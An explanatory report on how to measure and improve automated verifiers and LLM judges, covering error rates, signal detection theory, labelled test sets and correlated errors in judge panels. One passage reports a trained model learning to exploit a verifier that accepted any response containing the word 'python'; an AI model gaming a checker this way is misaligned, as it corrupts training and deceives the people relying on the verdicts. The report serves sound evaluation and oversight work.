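# Making an Automated Verifier Trustworthy: Execution, Reference Answers, Judges from Other Model Families, Yes/No Checklists and Error-Seeking Prompts Compared

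## What a verifier does and how its verdict can be wrong

An automated verifier is a program or AI model that decides whether another system's output is acceptable. The output may be a number, a proof, a legal answer or a change to a codebase, and the verdict is usually pass or fail. Some verifiers are ordinary software, such as a script that compares the last line of a maths solution with an answer key. Others, called judges, are language models that read the output and assess it. The research literature calls this approach "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model).

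The main reason to automate this work is volume. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, with AI agents accounting for over 80% of the growth, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same gap between code output and review at OpenAI and adds a safety reason, which is that code-writing systems can't be assumed to be correct or trustworthy, so their work has to be checked. A model now reviews every proposed code change inside OpenAI. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a similar system that runs on nearly every change at Anthropic, where code output per engineer had tripled in a year.

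The same model often writes the work and checks it. In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

### Where the verdicts go

Some verdicts are advice to a person, while others take effect directly, as in Meta's code review system, RADAR. By the time Adams and colleagues wrote about it, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 code changes and merged more than 331,000 of them, some without a human reviewer. Before RADAR accepts a change automatically, a judge has to report a confidence of at least 8 out of 10 and find no sign of risk. PyTorch, the open-source machine learning project, has adopted a version of this for code from its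 own maintainers, according to InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026). Outside software, a judge can screen a question-answering system's answers before they reach users. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, study judges that check whether the documents an answer cites were still in force on the date in question.

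A verifier can also choose among answers. In rejection sampling, one model (the solver) keeps producing answers to a problem until the verifier accepts one. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that with unlimited attempts, the accuracy of this method approaches the share of accepted answers that are correct. If the verifier rejects a correct answer, the solver just tries again, but accepting a wrong answer ends the search.

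Faulty verdicts also affect benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) notes that many of the major open evaluation pipelines use judges, and a faulty verdict there becomes part of a model's published score. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its benchmark's own verifiers, 24 of which made the verifier reject correct work. The benchmark's developers had first blamed the model in 27 of the 28 cases.

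In training, the verdict is the reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors, most of them on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In this method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a verifier scores each as 1 or 0, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring responses more likely, including wrong ones that the verifier accepted.

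### Two errors with confusing names

A false acceptance happens when the verifier passes a wrong output, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that pass. A false rejection happens when the verifier fails a correct output, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that fail. A false acceptance rate of 30% means that 30% of wrong outputs pass. This is easy to confuse with the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, which cannot be calculated from the false acceptance rate alone.

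Most papers write "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but the meaning of "positive" varies. For Gupta and Joshi, a false positive is a wrong response that earns a reward. In *CP-Agent* (2026), on a system for programming contests, it is a correct program that fails a test. In *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), on AI-assisted economic theory, it is an objection that the verifier should not have raised. Each usage is reasonable, since a verifier can be seen as looking for good answers or for faults. "Precision" varies in the same way. Lu and colleagues use it to mean the share of accepted answers that are correct, while Trębacz and colleagues use it to mean, roughly, the share of a reviewer's complaints that are justified, so two verifiers with "high precision" may have opposite strengths. This report uses only "false acceptance" and "false rejection", and converts other people's figures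 to these terms.

Verifiers differ widely in how often they accept invalid work and reject valid work. In *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), 14 models judged AI-written feedback on 366 faulty student programs. They typically rejected less than 4% of the valid feedback but accepted more than 75% of the invalid feedback. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite pattern in checking programs that 19 models wrote for agents' tasks. Depending on the model, the programs failed to accept 30% to 79% of valid solutions and failed to reject 4% to 21% of invalid ones. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier with 33.6% false acceptances and 16.2% false rejections, and a rule-based checker with no false acceptances and 10.4% false rejections. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of the errors depends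 more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on whether it is a program or a model.

A verifier can do well on either rate while doing badly on the other. For example, a judge that flags every citation of an old document will catch all the outdated ones, but it will also flag those that were valid for the date in question. Shah and colleagues therefore included answers that cite the same old document for a date when it was still in force. In a pilot, these answers showed that an open model flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date.

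Whether missed mistakes or false alarms do more harm depends on how the verifier is used. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate over-sensitive checks during training, where the priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible. For a reviewer that talks to programmers, they would rather miss some bugs than raise many false alarms, because people bypass a noisy tool. They value a reported bug by multiplying the chance that it is real by the harm that catching it prevents, then subtracting both a person's effort to check it and the chance that it is spurious times the harm of a false alarm. A verifier that catches more bugs can therefore be less useful if it also raises too many false alarms.

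### The same judge on better and worse work

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs and 700 are correct. The base rate, the share of outputs that are correct before any check, is then 70%. Suppose also that a judge wrongly accepts 30% of the wrong outputs and wrongly rejects 10% of the correct ones. Both error rates are slightly lower than those of the language-model verifier on MATH-500.

The judge accepts 90 of the 300 wrong outputs and rejects 210. It accepts 630 of the 700 correct outputs and rejects 70. Of the 720 outputs it accepts, 90 (12.5%) are wrong, compared with 30% without the judge.

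Now give the same judge the work of a better system, with 950 correct outputs in 1,000.

| | 700 of 1,000 correct | 950 of 1,000 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and accepted | 630 | 855 |
| Wrong and accepted | 90 | 15 |
| Correct and rejected | 70 | 95 |
| Wrong and rejected | 210 | 35 |
| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | 12.5% | 1.7% |
| Share of rejected outputs that are correct | 25% | 73% |

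The judge is exactly as good as before, but now only 1.7% of what it accepts is wrong, while 73% of what it rejects is correct, so it can look very good or very bad depending on which figure is used. Anyone reviewing the rejections will find that most of them are mistaken, and may reasonably stop taking them seriously.

In general, if *b* is the base rate, *a* the false acceptance rate and *r* the false rejection rate, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is

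$$\frac{(1-b)\,a}{(1-b)\,a + b\,(1-r)}.$$

Lu and colleagues measure a verifier's benefit by its gain, the share of accepted answers that are correct minus the solver's accuracy. In the example, the gain falls from 17.5 percentage points at the lower base rate (87.5 minus 70) to about 3.3 points at the higher one, because a more accurate solver leaves fewer wrong answers for the verifier to reject.

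Overall accuracy is a particularly bad guide here. With 950 correct outputs, the judge gives the right verdict 89% of the time, while a judge that accepts everything is right 95% of the time. Similarly, only about 7.5% of the feedback in Jain and colleagues' data was invalid, so judges that missed most of the bad feedback could still have high accuracy. The mix of errors also changes with the base rate. In the example, false acceptances make up 56% of the judge's mistakes in the first case and 14% in the second. *SLMJury* (2026) reports that roughly 60–65% of the mistakes of its three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers, but this figure depends on the test set as well as the judges.

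Meta's results need the same care, because they don't show how often the judge inside RADAR passes a bad change. Changes that went through RADAR caused production incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and engineers reverted them a third as often. Those are good results for the whole system, but RADAR admits only changes that already look safe, partly by using a separate model to score risk, so most of them would have done no harm even without review.

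### Errors that vary and errors that return

A false acceptance rate of 30% can come from chance error or systematic error. Chance error varies from run to run, so the same judge can give the same output different verdicts, while systematic error recurs on every run.

In the first case, the judge accepted 90 wrong outputs. If its errors were purely random, with every wrong output equally likely to be accepted, it would accept only about 27 of those 90 on a second reading. If its errors were purely systematic, it would accept all 90 on every reading.

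Real judges show both. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses fifty times each, on 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the judge's own majority. The median question had only 4% to 6% of such verdicts, but for each judge eight questions had more than 20%. Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality, so verdicts on easier comparisons would probably vary less. Setting the models' temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced the variation but did not remove it. One of the two models also preferred whichever response came first. This preference persisted across all fifty repetitions, and the first response won the majority on 21 of the 29 questions.

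A judge can therefore be consistent and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers. Two of them, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability above 0.95. But when shown each pair of responses in both orders, Qwen favoured one position about 69% of the time and Gemini about 62%, where an unbiased judge would stay near 50%. Scores also tend to vary more between judges than between repeated runs of one judge. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the scores of three judges on the same output varied two to four times as much as the scores of one judge over ten runs.

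A checking program often has almost no random error, but anything its author overlooked affects every run. Yin and colleagues describe a verifier that GPT-6 Astra wrote for a credit-card task. Its list of permitted tools left out a harmless read-only query, so it rejected all nine valid solutions. Most false rejections in the records they analysed followed this pattern, with 88% to 96% coming from verifiers that had rejected every solution to their task.

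Training makes a verifier's systematic errors worse, because a model can learn to trigger them. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Egashira and colleagues trained a model on arithmetic tasks with a verifier that wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". The model succeeded on its first attempt 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% when trained with a clean verifier. Unsystematic errors mostly slow learning. Adding more judges does not reliably prevent errors, because judges share mistakes. Nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

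### Five ways to change the check

If repeating a check doesn't remove its systematic errors, the check needs different information, a different model, or a different question.

Execution and reference answers change the information the verifier has. Execution means running the output, or a test of it, and observing the result. A reference answer is one that someone has already accepted as correct and that the verifier can see while it decides. New information can settle a question that reading has not. Agarwal (2026), in *Refute-or-Promote*, recounts how ten AI reviewers unanimously agreed that the OpenSSL library had a security hole, which a single test showed did not exist. Sometimes the evidence is already in the record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, something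 in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

One way to check a model's output is to have a model from another family judge it. A family is a set of models from one developer or built on one base model, and the hope is that a model with a different origin will make different mistakes.

Checklists and error-seeking prompts change the question the judge answers. A checklist replaces one overall judgement with several yes/no questions. An error-seeking prompt instructs the judge to find faults in the output or refute it, rather than to decide whether it is correct. Neither method gives the judge new facts, so any improvement has to come from information it already had but was not using.

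## Testing the verifier on cases whose answers are known

The direct way to measure a verifier's two error rates is to give it outputs already known to be right or wrong and count its mistakes. The set needs enough outputs of both kinds, and the correct ones must resemble the wrong ones. Otherwise, the verifier may separate them by a feature unrelated to correctness.

### Building the test set

A test of the verifier should start with real outputs from the system it will check, and the correct ones should be identified before the verifier sees them. Sometimes a reliable record of the correct answers already exists. Shah and colleagues used the index of RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the publisher notes there which document replaced which.

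When people have to supply the labels, they often disagree. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten AI safety researchers scored research proposals that an AI model had written. At first, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a pair only 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs, found that some came from misreadings, and revised their scores. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence, and to an estimated 77% for the 92 pairs in the final benchmark, where the two scores also had to differ by at least two points on a five-point scale. Dropping disputed items makes the labels more trustworthy but also makes the test easier than the real work, so it's worth recording how many were dropped.

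Real errors may be too rare to test the verifier on. In the better system of the earlier example, 50 outputs in 1,000 are wrong, so someone would have to label about 1,000 outputs to find 50 errors. The usual remedy is to plant errors by changing correct outputs so that they are wrong in a known way. The errors worth planting are the kinds that the system makes and the kinds that would do the most harm if the verifier missed them.

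Planting errors well takes some work. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research organisation RAND that automates much of it. To plant a violation in the record of an AI agent's actions, one model plans the edits, another rewrites the agent's messages, and a third can check that the edited record really breaks the rule. People still had to correct 14 of the 16 records with planted violations, mainly because safety guardrails limited what the editing model would write. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones, since an edit can leave the rest of the text inconsistent, so the test should include whatever real errors are available and report them separately. If a verifier catches 95% of planted errors and 60% of real ones, the 60% is the better guide to how well it works.

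Each faulty item needs a correct partner that differs from it as little as possible. For each of 48 replaced documents, Shah and colleagues wrote a faulty answer that cites the document after it was replaced and a correct answer that cites it before it was replaced. A second correct answer cites the new document, and a third cites an old document that was still in force because a newer one had updated it without replacing it. The third reveals whether a judge marks an answer as faulty whenever there is a newer document on the same subject.

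The verifier should judge these items one at a time and in random order, with nothing to indicate which contain planted errors. Shah and colleagues removed every sentence in which a document stated the replacement outright, but they left the titles unchanged, and two of them gave the answer away. Whoever tunes the verifier's prompt should use other items, or the prompt will come to fit the test.

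Tests should also give the verifier the same prompt, settings and supporting material it gets in real use, including any faults in that material. With a correct list of replacements in the prompt, the four judges in Shah and colleagues' main experiment caught 47 or 48 of the 48 faults. A lookup in the list would have caught all 48, so we learn little about the judges from this result. When the researchers deleted half the entries, every judge caught fewer of the faults those entries covered than it had with no list.

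Testers also have to decide whether a rejection counts when the verifier gives the wrong reason. Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge said that the cited document had been replaced. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to 19 of the 48 answers that cited the current document, but never because it thought the document was out of date. Scoring by reason shows whether the judge understands the error. But if any objection blocks an answer in practice, those 19 are still false rejections, so both counts are worth keeping.

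### Why the catch rate is not enough

The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the verifier rejects, or 100% minus the false acceptance rate. A verifier that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless, because it gives right and wrong outputs the same verdict.

Qwen 2.5 32B, the open model in Shah and colleagues' pilot, came close to this. It caught 42 of the 48 faults, about as many as the leading models did, but it also rejected 43 of the 48 correct answers, which cited the same documents at a date when they were still in force. Subtracting the false rejection rate from the catch rate gives −2 percentage points, so Qwen was no more likely to reject a wrong answer than a correct one. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored +92 points on the same measure for the first 24 replacements. Adding two worked examples to the prompt, one of which showed a correct answer passing, cut Qwen's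 false rejections from 43 to 5, so its problem was partly due to how it had been instructed.

Statisticians call this difference Youden's J. It is a better headline figure than the catch rate because a verifier that rejects everything, accepts everything or flips a coin scores zero, while a perfect one scores 100 points. The judge in the running example, with 30% false acceptances and 10% false rejections, scores 70 − 10 = 60 points.

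It also has an advantage over the figure that Norman and colleagues recommend, Cohen's kappa, which measures how far a judge's agreement with the labels exceeds chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is how often the judge and the labels agree, and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by luck alone. Kappa is certainly more informative than raw agreement. On MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues found that 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. But kappa depends on the base rate. For the judge in the running example it is 0.61 when 70% of outputs are correct and 0.34 when 95% are, although the judge has not changed. J is 60 points in both cases.

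J doesn't show the direction of the errors. In Dev and colleagues' test on agent records, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each right on 26 of 32 records. Claude accepted 5 of 16 violations and rejected 1 of 16 compliant records, while Gemini accepted 2 violations and rejected 4 compliant records. Both have a J of 62.5 points, but someone worried about missed violations would prefer Gemini. Both error rates should therefore appear next to J. With so few records, the difference between the two models could easily be luck.

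### Separating discrimination from strictness

A judge that catches more errors than another may be better at recognising them, or it may just reject answers more readily. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study human observers, can distinguish between these explanations.

Suppose that each output arouses some amount of suspicion in the judge, and that the judge rejects when the suspicion passes a threshold. Wrong outputs arouse more suspicion on average, but the two ranges overlap. The standard model treats both as normal distributions with the same spread. Sensitivity, written *d′* and read "d-prime", is the distance between their averages in standard deviations. The criterion *c* is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If *H* is the catch rate, *F* the false rejection rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution, then

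$$H = \Phi\left(\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right), \qquad F = \Phi\left(-\tfrac{d'}{2} - c\right).$$

Writing *z* for the inverse of Φ and solving for the two unknowns gives

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right].$$

In the running example, *H* is 0.70 and *F* is 0.10. Since z(0.70) = 0.52 and z(0.10) = −1.28, *d′* is 1.81 and the criterion *c* is 0.38. A positive criterion means the judge leans towards accepting, and a negative one towards rejecting. The table shows what happens if only the threshold moves.

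| Criterion *c* | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | J, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.38 (running example) | 30% | 10% | 60 |
| 0 | 18% | 18% | 63 |
| −0.38 | 10% | 30% | 60 |
| −1.00 | 3% | 54% | 43 |

The judge in all four rows is equally able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones. A change of wording, such as telling the judge to look for errors, can move it from one row to another. A fall in the false acceptance rate from 30% to 3% therefore doesn't show by itself that the judge has become better at telling them apart.

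These formulas assume normal distributions with equal spread, which can't be checked from one pair of error rates. Also, if a judge catches every error, z(*H*) is infinite, so researchers usually add half an item to each count and one to each total before computing the rates. When the catch rate is very high, the result depends heavily on that adjustment and on one or two items.

Both points matter for *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed application of the theory to AI judges. It studied how a judge is affected by seeing a procedural trace, an account of the steps that another model says it took. Each of the 19 tasks asked for a restaurant that met several requirements. The recommendation either met them all or broke exactly one. If it broke one, the customer reviews shown to the judge always included the one that exposed the violation. The trace had four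 levels: none, a short summary, a walkthrough of every requirement, and a walkthrough that also claimed to have double-checked the requirement at issue. Five judges saw each version three times, with and without labels showing which restaurant each review described.

The judges caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of trace detail, so confident traces rarely led them to accept bad work. But when the reviews had no labels, the false rejection rate rose from 39% with no trace to 60% with a detailed one. The rate for Qwen3-Next-80B rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for two Claude Opus models rose by only about 10 points. In about 60% of the false rejections, a stated reason was that it was unclear which restaurant a review described. Labels removed that objection, but longer traces still increased false rejections in the three judges that were not Claude models. Asking for confidence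 scores would not have helped with Qwen, the worst judge, because it reported 94% confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95% when it rightly accepted one.

On the unlabelled reviews, the criterion fell from −0.94 with no trace to −1.59 with a detailed trace, while *d′* rose from 2.42 to 2.66. Chen and colleagues conclude that the trace moved the threshold and left sensitivity intact. The change in threshold is well supported, but the claim about sensitivity rests on very few verdicts. The judges missed about 4 of 285 errors with no trace and none with a detailed trace. If they had missed four again, *d′* would have been about 1.9. The errors were so easy to catch that the experiment could hardly detect a change in sensitivity, which is a good reason to plant some difficult ones.

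Chen and colleagues calculate that, with equal numbers of correct and wrong recommendations, the extra strictness of the detailed trace is worthwhile only if a missed error is about fifteen times as bad as a false rejection.

### How far to trust the measured rates

A verifier that catches all 50 planted errors could still have a false acceptance rate of about 6%. If the true rate were *a*, the chance of catching all 50 would be $(1-a)^{50}$, which stays above 5% until *a* reaches 5.8%. That makes 5.8% the upper limit at the usual 95% confidence level. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of errors, so lowering it to 1% takes about 300 errors without a miss.

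The uncertainty is larger when the verifier makes mistakes. If it accepts 15 of 50 planted errors, its estimated false acceptance rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 19% to 44%. Two verifiers with rates of 25% and 35% on a test of this size might well be equally good. Running both on the same items helps, because only the items on which they differ count towards the comparison. But Shah and colleagues point out that the verifiers must differ on at least six items, all in favour of the same one, before the result reaches the conventional 5% significance level.

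Running each item several times does not make up for having few items. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 verdicts on 19 tasks and treated the task as the unit when they calculated their intervals. More runs on those tasks would measure the judges' performance on them more precisely, but would give little information about performance on other tasks.

Once the error rates are known, they can correct a pass rate. In the symbols used earlier (base rate *b*, false acceptance rate *a*, false rejection rate *r*), the verifier will pass a share

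$$p = b(1-r) + (1-b)\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b = \frac{p - a}{(1-r) - a}.$$

In the running example, the judge passes 72% of outputs, so the true rate is (0.72 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 70%. For the better system, the judge passes 87%, and the formula gives a true rate of 95%. The better system is therefore 25 points ahead, though the raw pass rates show a lead of only 15. A verifier multiplies every real difference between systems by the denominator, J, which is 0.60 here.

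The correction depends on accurate error rates. If the 30% false acceptance rate came from 50 planted errors, with its interval of 19% to 44%, the corrected figure could be anywhere from about 61% to 75%, even with the false rejection rate known exactly. The formula divides by J, so its result is meaningless when J is close to zero, as it was for Qwen in the document test. If the planted errors are easier to catch than real ones, the measured false acceptance rate will be too low and the correction will be wrong. With several judges, researchers can fit a correction across all of them at once, but they still need realistic labelled errors.

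### Consistency tests

Checking whether a verifier is consistent requires no labels, but it doesn't show whether the verdicts are correct. An output and a reworded copy of it should get the same verdict, whatever the right verdict is. Dev and colleagues' software includes several consistency tests, which reword a response, change its length or layout, or resubmit it unchanged. It also includes a label flip test, which rewrites a response so that the correct verdict reverses. A judge that passes everything would get a perfect score on the consistency tests but could fail the label flip test completely.

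Dev and colleagues ran four judges on samples from existing benchmarks. On FORTRESS, which concerns misuse of AI in national security and public safety, the judges averaged 83% on resubmitted responses and 50% on flipped ones. Most of the samples held only ten responses, so one response can move a judge's score by ten points. Samples this small can reveal a weakness but are far too small to rank the judges. The judges also did poorly on the three layout tests with student essays, which they had to score from 1 to 6, averaging between 35% and 53% on each test.

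Norman and colleagues make the same point on a much larger scale, with about 541,000 verdicts. Qwen 3 8B, one of the two judges with a strong preference for one position, had the highest repeatability they measured, at 0.992. But on JudgeBench, whose labels record which of two answers is objectively correct, its kappa was 0.29, the third lowest of 21 judges. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge before deployment by showing it each pair in both orders and running it at least three times with caching switched off, because a cache would return the stored verdict and make the judge look perfectly consistent.

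Norman and colleagues also recommend using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness, because a judge's rank can differ greatly between them. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. They suppressed the judges' built-in reasoning in these tests, so some models may do better in normal use. Still, if a judge's rank can differ this much between two public benchmarks, neither can replace testing the judge on the outputs it will check.

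### Retesting when the model changes

A newer or generally stronger model isn't necessarily a better judge. In *TASTE*, Baig and colleagues asked 19 models which of two safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. Guessing would score 50%, and human researchers would score an estimated 77%. The models scored between 41% and 60%, with Claude Fable 5 highest. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although the paper lists both among the leaders on general tests of AI agents. Almost all the models were within two standard deviations of chance.

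With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the benchmark provides little evidence about which of these models is the better judge. Still, the results are a clear reason not to assume that the latest model judges proposals well. The failures are partly systematic. Swapping the order of two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that.

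A judge's performance depends on its settings as well as on the choice of model. Fable 5 scored 60% at its highest reasoning effort and 48% at its lowest, so someone who tested it at the highest and deployed it at the lowest to save money would overestimate its performance. Changes to the prompt or the supporting material can also affect performance, as can unannounced updates by the model's provider, which Norman and colleagues list as a known problem with hosted models. The practical answer is to keep the labelled test set, rerun it after every change and on a regular schedule, and use the new error rates in any pass-rate correction.

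## What repeated verdicts and larger panels can fix

The simplest response to an unreliable judge is to run it several times, or to run several judges, and take the majority verdict. How much this helps depends on how much of the error is random and whether different judges make different mistakes.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The argument for majority voting goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It assumes that voters answer a two-way question independently, and that each is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states the modern result that, as an odd number of voters grows, the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty. If *p* is 0.7, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters and 90% of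 the time with nine. This happens because the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 70% as votes are added, and 70% is a majority.

*Odds Law* (2026), a theoretical paper on verification, points out that the theorem also implies that if each vote is right less than half the time, the majority verdict from many votes is almost certain to be wrong.

Voters can fail to be independent even if they never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists common causes, such as shared evidence and shared concepts, that make one voter's error a sign that others have erred too. If we look only at items where the common causes are the same, the votes may well be independent. But then the voters must be right more than half the time on every such kind of item, and they probably aren't on misleading ones.

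In the running example, the judge accepts 30% of wrong outputs. If every wrong output has the same 30% chance of acceptance, a majority of nine runs will accept only about 10% of them. But suppose the 300 wrong outputs include 200 obvious ones, which the judge accepts 10% of the time, and 100 deceptive ones, which it accepts 70% of the time. A single run still accepts 90 of the 300, or 30%. A majority of nine accepts almost none of the obvious ones and about 90 of the deceptive ones, so the rate is still about 30%. With more runs it rises towards 33%, because the majority ends up accepting every deceptive output.

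Voting can therefore affect two judges with the same false acceptance rate very differently. Running a judge several times on each item of the labelled test set shows whether its mistakes are spread thinly over many items or concentrated on a few.

### Programs that failed together

Engineers met the same problem decades ago in N-version programming, a method of making software more reliable. Several programmers write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the output most of them agree on. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for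 each version so that a common test would not filter out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another version that had already been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those inputs.

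About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed appeared at both universities. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer overlooked that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees. As one possible explanation, Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different people to the same fault.

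Knight and Leveson tested only one fairly small program. They concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that it never works. Some of the method's supporters disputed the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it. The idea is attracting interest again because language models have made extra versions cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Producing versions more cheaply does not reduce the faults they share.

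### Counting effective votes

A formula from survey sampling turns shared error into a number of effective votes, meaning the number of fully independent judges that would carry the same information as the panel. For each item, let $e_j$ be 1 if judge *j* is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that there are *k* judges, that each $e_j$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the panel's average error is then

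$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j\right) = \frac{k\sigma^2 + k(k-1)\rho\sigma^2}{k^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{k}\left[1 + (k-1)\rho\right].$$

With *n* independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal and solving for *n* gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}.$$

A panel of *k* judges has *k* effective votes if their errors are uncorrelated and one if they always err together. When the correlations differ between pairs, the formula uses their mean as $\rho$. Nine judges with a mean correlation of 0.391 have 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 effective votes, while five judges with the same mean correlation have 1.95. As *k* grows, the number of effective votes approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation no panel can exceed about 2.6.

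The formula describes how much averaging reduces the variance of the panel's error. It doesn't give the accuracy of a majority vote, which also depends on how often each judge is right and on which items.

### Nine judges from seven families

The correlation of 0.391 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), the most thorough measurement of this kind. The panel had two models each from OpenAI and Meta and one each from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba, Mistral and DeepSeek. Most of the work was on natural language inference, in which the judge reads two statements and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In a variant called AlphaNLI, the judge decides which of two hypotheses better explains some observations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each of three datasets. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli treated the most common label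 as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judges picked the better of two responses.

Kohli also simulated how accurate the majority would be if the judges voted independently but each kept its own pattern of errors at each of three difficulty levels.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Accuracy of the nine-judge majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
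| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted majority if votes were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, and by a margin well within chance. This comparison is slightly unfair to the panel, because the best judge (Qwen3-32B on MNLI, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI) is known only after scoring every judge against the correct answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so using the panel would have gained about 4.5 points on average over picking a judge blindly. With a labelled test set, finding the best judge and running it alone is cheaper and, on these results, at least as good.

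Agreement among all nine judges was weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it appears. They were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items and wrong on 9.1% of those, while independent judges of the same quality would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, where the majority was wrong on 37% of the items.

Item difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation between the judges' errors. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, as measured by how much people disagreed, the mean correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. Most of the original correlation therefore comes from something that the models share and people don't. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature all left the number of effective votes almost unchanged. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered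 it to 1.94. Pairs of judges from the same developer shared only slightly more errors than other pairs.

More complex ways of combining the votes did little better than a simple majority. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each judge's error rates from how the judges agree, without labels, scored 70.7% on MNLI, below the simple majority. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy scored 72.2%. Kohli also tried weights that account for correlations between judges, which raised accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowered it on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. Dropping one judge sometimes worked better, and the majority became more accurate when this was done with any of six of the nine judges.

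The main limit of these results is the choice of items. Kohli drew equal numbers with low, medium and high human disagreement, and at least 80% of the annotators agreed on only 179 of the 1,000 MNLI items. For many of the others, a "wrong" verdict may be a reasonable reading. When all nine judges missed the most common label, an average of 35% of people had given the panel's answer. The 22-point gap between the real and the predicted majority on MNLI is probably larger than it would be on questions with clear answers. Ambiguity is not the whole explanation, though, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes on the 179 clear items, and fewer still on RewardBench, where the correct answers are fixed.

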